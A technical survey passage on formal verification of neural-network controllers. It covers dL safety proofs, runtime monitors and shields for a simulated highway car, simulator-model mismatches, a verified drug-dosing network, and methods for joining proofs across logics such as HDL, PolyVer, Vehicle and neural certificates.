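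Vehicle implements part of what Mitsch only sketched, the path from one specification to training, network verification and a safety proof. However, the engineer has to find ψ, whereas CESAR can compute the guards for the systems it handles. Vehicle also does not produce a runtime monitor. Stopping distances would currently be difficult to handle because they are nonlinear. Vehicle can express nonlinear specifications, but existing nonlinear network verifiers do not yet support the standard format it needs to work with them.

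Daggitt and colleagues, who include Teuber, point out that Teuber's earlier work with dL connected the network result to the KeYmaera X proof by a pen-and-paper argument. Vehicle makes this connection by computer, but the theorem prover still accepts the statement about the network without checking it, so a mistake in Vehicle or the network verifier could lead to a false theorem. Daggitt and colleagues hope to close this gap by having network verifiers produce proofs that the theorem prover can check.

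## 2025: several techniques tried together on a highway car

In 2025 Prebet and colleagues tried part of Mitsch's proposal on a simulated car, using a single dL proof to monitor, shield and verify the neural networks that drove it. They were responding to a challenge from ABZ, a formal methods conference, whose organizers had supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and some trained networks.

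The cars drive in a single lane. In each control cycle, the network receives the positions and speeds of its own car and up to four others. It outputs a number each for braking, idling (holding the current speed) and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest number. If there is a tie, the car takes the slower action.

### Two cars in one lane

The dL model replaces the fixed line of the braking example with a moving car. The car in front can change its acceleration at any moment, while the controlled car's controller runs at least once every T seconds. The strength of the controlled car's brakes may vary during the journey, but full braking always delivers at least b. The car in front can brake at up to B, where B is at least b.

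Let d be the gap between the cars, v the speed of the controlled car and w the speed of the car in front. If the car in front brakes at B and the controlled car at b, the gap after both have stopped is

m = d + w²/2B − v²/2b.

This is the slack from the braking example plus the distance the car in front still travels. Because the car in front brakes at least as hard, the gap is smallest either at the start or after both cars have stopped. The invariant therefore only has to require that d is not negative and m is positive.

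Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that the two cars never collide, however long the trip, if a crash was still avoidable at the start. They also proved this for when the other car is behind. To an observer moving at the top speed, both cars appear to roll backward and accelerating to the top speed looks like braking to a halt, so the same argument works with acceleration in place of braking.

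### From an acceleration to three outputs

The proved envelope chooses an acceleration, whereas the network outputs three numbers. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second controller that picks any three numbers, turns the highest into an acceleration and applies the same safety test. They then proved the refinement

model(three-output controller) ≤ (y₁ := ∗; y₂ := ∗; y₃ := ∗; model(proved controller)).

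The program on the right can therefore reach every state that the program on the left can, so the safety proof carries over. The three assignments are necessary because the proved controller never changes the outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃.

ModelPlex derived a controller monitor from the three-output controller, but the monitor included quantities that the network does not receive, such as the clock and the controlled car's current acceleration. The researchers removed these quantities and proved that the shorter formula is equivalent under stated assumptions, for example that the surrounding software turns each output into the right acceleration. KeYmaera X took about three minutes to check all the proofs, and more than half of that time was spent on this simplification.

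The shorter formula covers only driving behind another car and sets a minimum slack for each action. The last column of the table uses illustrative values for two cars at 20 m/s: T = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 3 m/s² and B = 4 m/s².

| Action | Slack required | Gap required |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | m > 0, which the invariant already ensures | 16.7 m |
| Idle | m > vT | 26.7 m |
| Accelerate at A | m > (1 + A/b)(vT + AT²/2) | 33.8 m |

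### One formula as monitor, shield and specification

Suppose the gap is 30 m and the network ranks accelerating first, idling second and braking third. The formula rules out accelerating and allows the other two actions. A monitor that uses the formula triggers the fallback controller, and the car brakes. A shield that uses it removes accelerating from the list, so the car idles. The network verifier NCubeV can use the formula and the invariant as a specification and report this state as a violation before the car is driven.

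For traffic with more than two cars, the specification also assumes that each car farther ahead is faster than the one behind it. Otherwise the car in front could hit the one ahead of it and stop more abruptly than its brakes allow. The assumption excludes some ordinary situations, such as the approach to a traffic jam.

### The first network

The first network had two layers of 256 ReLUs, almost twice as many units as the largest network in the 2024 case studies. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs in the simulator's default traffic. The researchers then used NCubeV to check it against a specification for two cars. After 3.6 hours the tool had listed 14,917 counterexample regions.

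Each region comes with one example input, which the researchers used to find starting points for simulations. They found 538 crashes in default traffic, all of which could have been prevented by braking in time. They found 3,593 crashes in simulations where the car in front made an emergency stop. A violation does not always end in a crash, because the car in front may keep going, or the network may choose a better action in the next cycle.

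The table shows the mean reward and the number of crashes in 1,000 runs, all starting inside the invariant. The figures for default traffic come from Prebet and colleagues' conference talk.

| Traffic | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
| Car in front brakes hard | 5.44, 996 crashes | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

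In default traffic, where the network had not been crashing, the monitor lowered the reward by about 5%, while the shield did not lower it. The shielded car idled in 6.3% of time steps, and the monitored car never idled. When the car in front braked hard, the two methods performed equally well.

### A retrained network

Prebet and colleagues changed the training to include more dangerous situations. They started 80% of the training runs inside the invariant, and in each control cycle another car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 ReLUs to make verification easier, and assumed that the brakes always deliver 5 m/s².

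The new network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a car braking hard in front, and it earned a mean reward of 16.08, compared with 5.44 for the first network. The first network had earned slightly more than 16.08 when it ran with a monitor or shield, and its brakes were weaker in those runs.

Verification still failed. This time the specification covered two to five cars, and after 1.9 hours NCubeV had listed 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with hard braking. The specifications differed, so these counts do not show that the second network was worse than the first. The clean record over 1,000 test runs put the crash rate below about 0.3% only for starting points drawn in the same way, and the verifier found starting points that this sampling rarely or never produced.

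Therefore, neither network was safe on its own. The guarantee for unlimited time covers only the car in the dL model with a monitor or shield.

### Where the model and the simulator disagreed

The team traced many of the faults to the simulator, which departed from the written specification in several ways.

| | Specification and dL model | Simulator | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brake" action | Slows a moving car | Lowers a target speed | The proof did not apply to the supplied networks |
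| Other drivers | May brake at full strength at any time | Rarely brake hard | The first network did not learn to react |
| Own brakes | May deliver less than the maximum | Always deliver the maximum | The first network relied on full braking |
| Motion | Continuous | Moves in small time steps | Some crashes were spurious |
| Speed | Between zero and the top speed | Occasionally outside this range | The shield would have switched itself off |

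In the supplied configuration, "brake" can make the car speed up. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target speed of 20 m/s, the action lowers the target to 15 m/s, and a separate speed controller then accelerates the car to 15 m/s. The researchers had to switch the simulator to direct control of acceleration and train their own networks. This setting was also easy to get wrong. The simulator takes a minimum and a maximum acceleration, but if a user enters a list of actions by mistake, it uses the first two entries as the range without a warning.

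The other drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers developed to study congestion. A learning agent in such traffic seldom meets a car making an emergency stop. The simulator also seemed to draw its starting positions from a small part of the possible range.

The researchers found the spurious crashes because they contradicted the dL proof. In 181 of the second network's crashes in default traffic, and in 40 with hard braking, the car still crashed in the simulator when the researchers made it brake fully from the start, which the proof rules out. The cause was the simulator's use of Euler's method, which treats speed as constant during each time step, so a braking car travels slightly too far in every step.

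For example, suppose both cars brake at 5 m/s², the controlled car from 30 m/s and the car in front from 10 m/s. They need 90 m and 10 m to stop, so a gap of 80.5 m leaves half a metre to spare. With ten steps per second, Euler's method gives stopping distances of 91.5 m and 10.5 m, so the simulated cars collide. They don't collide with 100 steps per second, which gives 90.15 m and 10.05 m. In the study, a finer step likewise removed the spurious crashes of the braking car, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

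The shield, a version of Justified Speculative Control, had a more serious problem. It switches off whenever the model monitor finds that the motion has departed from the model, which happened so often in highway-env that the shield would have been off most of the time. The researchers therefore replaced the model monitor with a check that the car is inside the invariant, and loosened the limits on speed.

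This was a sensible repair, but it weakens the claim that the shield provably prevented the crashes. The safety theorem applies only if the motion fits the model, and the experiment no longer checked this. The absence of crashes in the simulator is therefore only experimental evidence. The monitored version also ran as ordinary Python code, without VeriPhy's guarantees about rounding and compilation.

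### Should the model or the simulator count as right?

Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct and the simulator as faulty because the organizers' written specification supported the model. They acknowledge that this is not always justified and that other projects may have no such document. Whether to trust the model or the simulator also seems to depend on how they disagree.

The time steps are a clear error in the simulator, since real cars do not move in jumps. The meaning of "brake" is a design decision. A real car could well have a speed controller between the network and the brakes, which the dL model would then have to describe. For other drivers, the simulator and the model can both be right, because the simulator represents typical traffic and the model represents everything a driver might do. In that case, the mistake is training only in typical traffic. The strength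 of the brakes would have to be measured on a real car.

Engineers can also measure the disagreement and include it in the model. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) estimates from data how far a detailed simulator departs from a simple mathematical model, and treats the difference as a disturbance whose limit depends on the state and the action. A controller designed to withstand this disturbance meets its specification in the simulator with high confidence. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated wheeled robot and a pendulum.

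For the highway car, such a disturbance could cover the small errors from Euler's method. It would not help much with a "brake" action that accelerates the car, because the disturbance would have to be larger than the braking. The method also uses the simulator as the reference, so it would treat the simulator's gentle traffic as normal.

### Other answers to the same challenge

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, kept the supplied networks and put a program around them that can replace their actions. It brakes whenever the gap is smaller than

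vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2b − w²/2B.

The formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published model of safe driving that the challenge document recommends. Rearranging the dL condition for accelerating gives the same distance. But the dL monitor has a separate, weaker condition for idling. At a gap of 30 m in the earlier example, the monitor would let the car hold its speed, while Bombarda and colleagues' rule would make the car brake. Their rule for the single-lane car also makes the car speed up when the gap is much larger than necessary, which the dL monitor never does.

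Like Prebet and colleagues, Bombarda and colleagues had to discover some of the simulator's assumptions by reading its code and experimenting. One is that the network detects cars only up to 200 m ahead. A car travelling at 40 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² needs 267 m to stop for a stationary car. The dL model assumes that the controller always has the position of the car in front, so its proof does not cover the danger of detecting that car too late. If Bombarda and colleagues kept the supplied configuration, their safety program also relied on the "brake" action that sometimes accelerates the car.

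A third entry, *On the Road Again (Safely)* (2025), used statistical model checking to analyze how well agents cope with disturbances.

### Which techniques the trials combined

The highway study used three of Mitsch's seven techniques: theorem proving, runtime monitoring and neural network verification. The researchers wrote the envelope by hand, although *CESAR* might have computed parts of it. They did not divide the system into components with contracts, extract rules from the networks or compute rewards from the monitor. They did use the proof's invariant to determine where most of the second network's training runs began.

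The missing reward, based on the monitor's safety margin, might have helped. The simulator's own reward did little to train the first network to leave room for an emergency stop, because such stops were rare in training. The margin would have penalized the network for following too closely even when the car in front kept going. The published study reports no test of this on the highway car.

The drug-dosing device of Daggitt and colleagues is a later trial with a different combination: training, network verification and a safety proof, all based on one specification. The device gives vancomycin, an antibiotic. After a dose D, the concentration in the blood at time t is

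C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where V is the blood volume, kₐ the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and kₑ the rate at which it removes the drug. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The device waits at least until the peak has passed before it gives the next dose. The network therefore only has to ensure that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose stays within the limit, and the proof extends this to any number of doses by induction.

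In the example Daggitt and colleagues exported to the theorem prover Rocq, kₐ is 4.5, kₑ is 3.5, V is 10 and the concentration limit is 30. With these values, each unit of the drug adds at most about 0.0415 to the concentration. At a concentration of 20, the network's dose may be at most about 240 units.

The network had layers of 128 and 64 units, and the verifier Marabou proved that it meets the specification. This is a safety proof for a trained network without a monitor, which the highway study did not achieve. But the task was much easier, because the condition has no squared terms like those in stopping distances. Daggitt and colleagues built the network to show that the specification can be met, and a network that never gives any drug would also meet it.

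Connecting the tools caused difficulties here too. Marabou cannot calculate with the exponentials in the formula, so the specification bounds them with fractions slightly above and below their true values, and the Rocq proof confirms these bounds. Rocq also has to handle the waiting time, because the moment of the peak may be an irrational number. Marabou's limited support for strict inequalities forced another change to the specification. The case study did not compare the proved model with an independent simulator, a check that revealed most of the problems Prebet and colleagues found.

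Neither trial used a physical machine. Bohrer and colleagues' earlier robot experiment combined a dL proof, monitors and verified machine code on hardware. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes the same approach on a ground robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, and in the simulator AirSim. These tests examined the protection around a controller, not the training or verification of a network. Kopylov and colleagues' off-road vehicle ran a trained network, but without the proved protection.

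ProVE-Lab lists current projects on controlling and monitoring industrial training robots and on generating Python code for them. In its SafeRails project, the lab is interviewing companies about possible commercial uses of verified protection systems for autonomous machines. Using a robot instead of a simulator would avoid the simulator's numerical errors, but the robot's motion could still differ from the model used in the proof, and the researchers would again have to decide how much deviation the monitor should accept.

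## 2025 to 2026: joining proofs written in different logics

In Mitsch's framework, the tools pass formulas to one another, but the same formula can mean different things in different tools. KeYmaera X calculates with exact real numbers, a Java program with integers of limited size, and a neural network with rescaled, rounded inputs. A proof about the whole car has to show that the separate results fit together. People often do this step on paper, as in VerSAILLE.

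### Two correct proofs and a false conclusion

Suppose an engineer programs the braking car's guard in Java, measuring distances in whole centimetres. To avoid fractions, the engineer multiplies both sides of the guard by a large constant, so each centimetre counts as 8 million. At 20 m/s, the car may accelerate only if it is more than 65.375 m from the line, which scales to 52.3 billion. A distance of 61 m scales to 48.8 billion, so the program should order braking.

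But an ordinary Java integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Larger results wrap around to the negative end of the range and count up from there. The program therefore compares about 760 million with 1,555 million and lets the car accelerate. Even if the car brakes at full force half a second later, it crosses the line by more than 4 m.

Both halves of the safety argument can have correct proofs. A proof in a logic for Java shows that the program brakes whenever its test fails. A proof in dL shows that the car is safe if it brakes whenever the guard is false. The test and the guard are written the same way, but the test is about Java integers and the guard is about real numbers.

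Timing can cause the same problem. Suppose the software proof shows that the program reads its sensors every 0.5 s, while the dL proof assumes that a new command takes effect at least every 0.5 s. If calculating a command takes between 0 and 0.2 s, a command can stay in force for 0.7 s. A car 65.5 m from the line at 20 m/s is allowed to accelerate, but after 0.7 s it has only 51 m left and needs 57 m to stop.

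### A common interface for program logics

*Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues; preprint 2025, journal version 2026) presents a logic in which the joining step is part of the proof. The logic is based on how satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, such as Z3, combine different kinds of data.

For example, suppose a formula requires that i = j + 1 and also that an array has different entries at positions i and j + 1. An arithmetic solver can derive that the two positions are equal and pass that equality to an array solver, which can then derive a contradiction. Each solver needs only its own rules and a way to exchange equalities.

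Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic (HDL) joins proofs written in different logics about programs. In HDL, a logic is a dynamic theory if it has variables, basic statements and programs that meet three conditions. Each variable's value must be changeable without changing the others. Each statement and program may depend on only finitely many variables. A program's effect may depend only on the values of the variables.

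These conditions are enough to derive general proof rules without any other facts about the programming language. One such rule is that a statement stays true while a program runs if the program changes none of the statement's variables.

An operation called lifting adds new constructs to a dynamic theory, together with proof rules for them. For instance, a designer could start with a language that has only assignments to integers. Lifting adds arbitrary values, tests, sequences, choices and loops, and a rule for proving properties of loops by induction. The designer can then prove, for instance, that a loop adding the numbers from 1 to n never gives more than n(n + 1)/2. Everything proved before lifting remains valid.

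Combination joins two dynamic theories. A state of the combined system is a pair with one half for each theory, and each theory's programs change only that theory's half. Mixed statements, such as "this Java integer equals that real number", link the halves. The result is another dynamic theory, so engineers can lift it or combine it with a third. An older technique called fibring combines formulas but not programs. It can describe a Java program followed by a stretch of motion, but not the loop a controller needs, which repeats the two any number of times.

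Teuber and colleagues checked in Isabelle, a general-purpose proof assistant, that all the proof rules are sound and that dL meets the conditions for a dynamic theory.

They proved on paper that combining two logics preserves relative completeness. A logic is relatively complete if its rules can prove every true formula, given an oracle that answers all questions that do not involve programs. The theorem requires both original logics to have this property, and the mixed statements must be able to compare whole numbers so that both sides can count the rounds of a loop. The theorem does not guarantee that a computer will find the proofs, because no algorithm can answer all the questions put to the oracle.

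### A Java controller and a stop sign

The case study in the HDL paper is a car that must not pass a stop sign. A Java program controls the car, and dL describes its motion. The program stores the distance p in centimetres, the speed q in centimetres per second and the acceleration c in centimetres per second squared. (The paper uses other letters for some of these.) It brakes fully if

10⁴(q + 1)² + (A − B)T(AT + 200(q + 1)) > −2 · 10⁴ · B(p − 1).

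Here A, B and T are also integers in hundredths, and B is negative. For the braking car they would be 200, −400 and 50. The inequality is the condition for having to brake, multiplied out. Adding 1 to the speed and subtracting 1 from the distance allows for rounding in the measurements. At 20 m/s, the distance required for accelerating therefore rises from 65.375 m to about 65.45 m.

The researchers used KeY, a theorem prover for Java, to prove that the program brakes fully whenever the inequality holds. This proof accounts for integer overflow, so it would expose the wrapping error described above. They separately proved in KeYmaera X that if the acceleration meets the usual conditions, the motion preserves the invariant x + v²/2B ≤ e, where e is the position of the sign and B is now the positive braking strength in dL.

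The combined system is a single program:

(controller; a := ∗; ?(c = 100a); motion; p := ∗; q := ∗; ?(p ≈ 100(e − x) ∧ q ≈ 100v))∗

The sign ≈ means equal after rounding to the nearest whole number. The program communicates by picking an arbitrary value and discarding every run in which the value is wrong. The theorem is that x ≤ e after any number of cycles. Its proof follows one cycle:

1. The controller runs. Java code cannot change x or v, so the invariant still holds, and the KeY result describes the chosen acceleration.
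2. The conversion from c to a and the limits on rounding imply that the acceleration meets the conditions in the dL proof. This step is pure arithmetic, and the researchers checked it in KeYmaera X.
3. The car moves, and the KeYmaera X result shows that the invariant still holds.
4. The program reads the new distance and speed, so p and q match the physical values again.

Induction then covers all later cycles.

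The proof that joins these steps is on paper, and it contains an inconsistency. The paper's main text links p to e − x, as above, but the detailed proof in the appendix has x − e. With the sign reversed, p would be negative in front of the stop sign and the program would brake permanently. The theorem would still be true, but it would describe a car that never accelerates. This is probably a slip in writing, and a program that checked the whole proof would have forced the two versions to agree. The researchers say that proofs of this size are too large for pen and paper, and they plan to turn their Isabelle work into a practical tool. Their list of logics confirmed in Isabelle does not include the Java logic.

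In the model, time passes only during the motion, so the Java calculation takes no time. A 0.2 s delay would invalidate the conclusion unless an engineer added it to the model.

HDL does not yet cover neural networks, learning or probability. An engineer could write a small network as a program in dL, as VerSAILLE does with its nondeterministic mirrors, but the HDL paper does not do this. HDL also has no rules about training. Probability would need a different definition of a program, because a dynamic theory records which states a program can reach but not how likely they are.

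### Translating everything into one language

A more common way to join proofs is to translate all the parts into one language. Tools translate programs from several languages into an intermediate language such as Boogie, Why3 or Viper, and a single verifier then checks the result. This works well for ordinary software, but Teuber and colleagues note that these intermediate languages have no natural way to express differential equations. A mistake in the translation could also make a false claim provable.

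The Unifying Theories of Programming describe programs from different languages as relations between states in one shared mathematical setting. A version in Isabelle also covers hybrid programs, so one proof assistant can check an argument about both software and motion. But someone first has to describe each language in that setting. Proofs from KeY or KeYmaera X also do not carry over, whereas HDL was designed to keep such proofs usable.

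### Contracts across programming languages

*PolyVer* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) leaves each component in its own language and translates only the contracts. It uses one verifier for components written in C and another for those in Rust. A model checker, a program that searches all behaviours of a finite model, then checks the whole system using the contracts in place of the code.

A language model writes the contracts. In one example, a train asks permission to pass through a section of track. The C code that answers may randomly refuse requests 0, 1 and 2 but must grant any later one. The language model's first contract said that the answer is "yes" exactly when the request number is at least 3. The C verifier rejected this because the code can also grant request 1. The next contract required a "yes" from request 3 onward and allowed either answer for earlier requests. This was correct,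 but it did not prevent the request number from changing, so the model checker found a false alarm in which 2 became 10. The language model then added a condition that the number stays the same.

The method can also find real faults. For example, a train that waits two minutes after each of three refusals and then takes ten minutes to pass needs 16 minutes, so it fails a 12-minute requirement.

The languages differ in ways that matter for safety. A Rust function in the train example adds 1 to a number but stops at the largest possible value, whereas other kinds of addition wrap around. The verifier for each language has such rules built in, so nobody has to describe the whole language again. Chen and colleagues assume that the verifiers, the model checker and the translation of the contracts are all correct. Their models have no differential equations.

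### Linking network verifiers to proof assistants

Vehicle, the specification language for neural networks, deals with another mismatch, which Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the embedding gap (*Vehicle*, 2024). Engineers write safety conditions in metres, but a network usually works with rescaled inputs. In the crosswind example, positions from −4 to 4 m become numbers from 0 to 1, so 3.25 m becomes about 0.906. If engineers rescale the condition by hand, they can only judge informally that the versions for different tools agree, so Vehicle includes the rescaling in the specification.

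The first version, in *Vehicle* (2022), connected the verifier Marabou to the proof assistant Agda. The network in its crosswind proof had over 20,000 nodes, about a thousand times as many as the networks in earlier proof-assistant proofs.

In the 2026 version by Daggitt and colleagues, what the result means still depends partly on the proof assistant. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle uses fractions there, which is valid only if the network does not use functions such as tanh. In Isabelle, the claim about the network appears as an explicit assumption of the theorem. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the verified network file so it can detect if someone later replaces the network.

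### Certificates that a solver can check

Another approach looks for one function that proves the whole claim, so there are no separate proofs to join. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a neural proof as a proof rule combined with a certificate. The proof rule is a theorem of the form "if a function with these properties exists, the system meets its requirement". The certificate is such a function, usually a neural network. The learned barrier functions and CLAPS certificates described earlier are certificates of this kind.

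A learner proposes a function that works on sample states, and an SMT solver searches all states for one where it fails. For the braking car, the learner might propose m = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the line. Under full braking, m should never fall below zero. The solver finds that it does, for example from d = 10 m and v = 10 m/s, where m is zero but the car needs 12.5 m to stop. The learner adds this state to its samples and might next propose d − v²/8, which works in every state.

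This approach can handle random disturbances, and it can train a controller and its certificate together. But SMT solvers are slow on large systems. Some researchers therefore replace the solver with a statistical estimate from the training samples, so the result is no longer a proof for all states. Abate names better scalability as an important goal for future work.

The table compares the routes.

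| Route | What users must trust | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| HDL | KeY, KeYmaera X and, for now, a joining proof on paper | Loops that mix existing software proofs with proofs about motion |
| Intermediate languages | Every translation and the common verifier | One set of automatic tools for many programming languages |
| Unifying Theories of Programming | The proof assistant and the description of each language | One checked proof for software and motion |
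| PolyVer | A verifier for each language, the model checker and the translation of contracts | Contracts found automatically for code in several languages |
| Vehicle | Its compiler and the network verifier | One specification for training, network verification and the safety proof |
| Neural certificates | The proof rule and the solver | Probabilities, and controllers trained together with their proofs |

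None of them covers the whole braking example, which would need a single argument covering Java code, a neural network, continuous motion and perhaps random disturbances.

### What the seven techniques can exchange

Some of Mitsch's seven techniques can already pass on proofs that another program checks. Others pass on only formulas, verdicts or numbers.

| Technique | What it passes on | Does a checked proof come with it? |
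|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | Theorems in dL | Yes |
| Component contracts | Theorems about components | Yes, if all the components are in dL |
| Runtime monitoring | A monitor formula or machine code | Yes, but VeriPhy's parser and drivers remain unproved |
| Control envelope synthesis | An invariant and guards | No, but KeYmaera X can prove them safe afterwards |
| Neural network verification | "Safe" or a list of counterexample regions | Usually not |
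| Explanation of trained networks | Rules | No |
| Reward shaping | Numbers | No |

A missing proof is more serious in some rows than in others. Later checks guard against a wrong invariant or reward, but a false "safe" result from a network verifier, or an extracted rule that omits an action, enters the safety theorem unchecked.

Checked proofs from network verifiers would therefore help most. The proof assistant Imandra already has a verified checker for proofs from Marabou, and Daggitt and colleagues hope to connect it to Vehicle.
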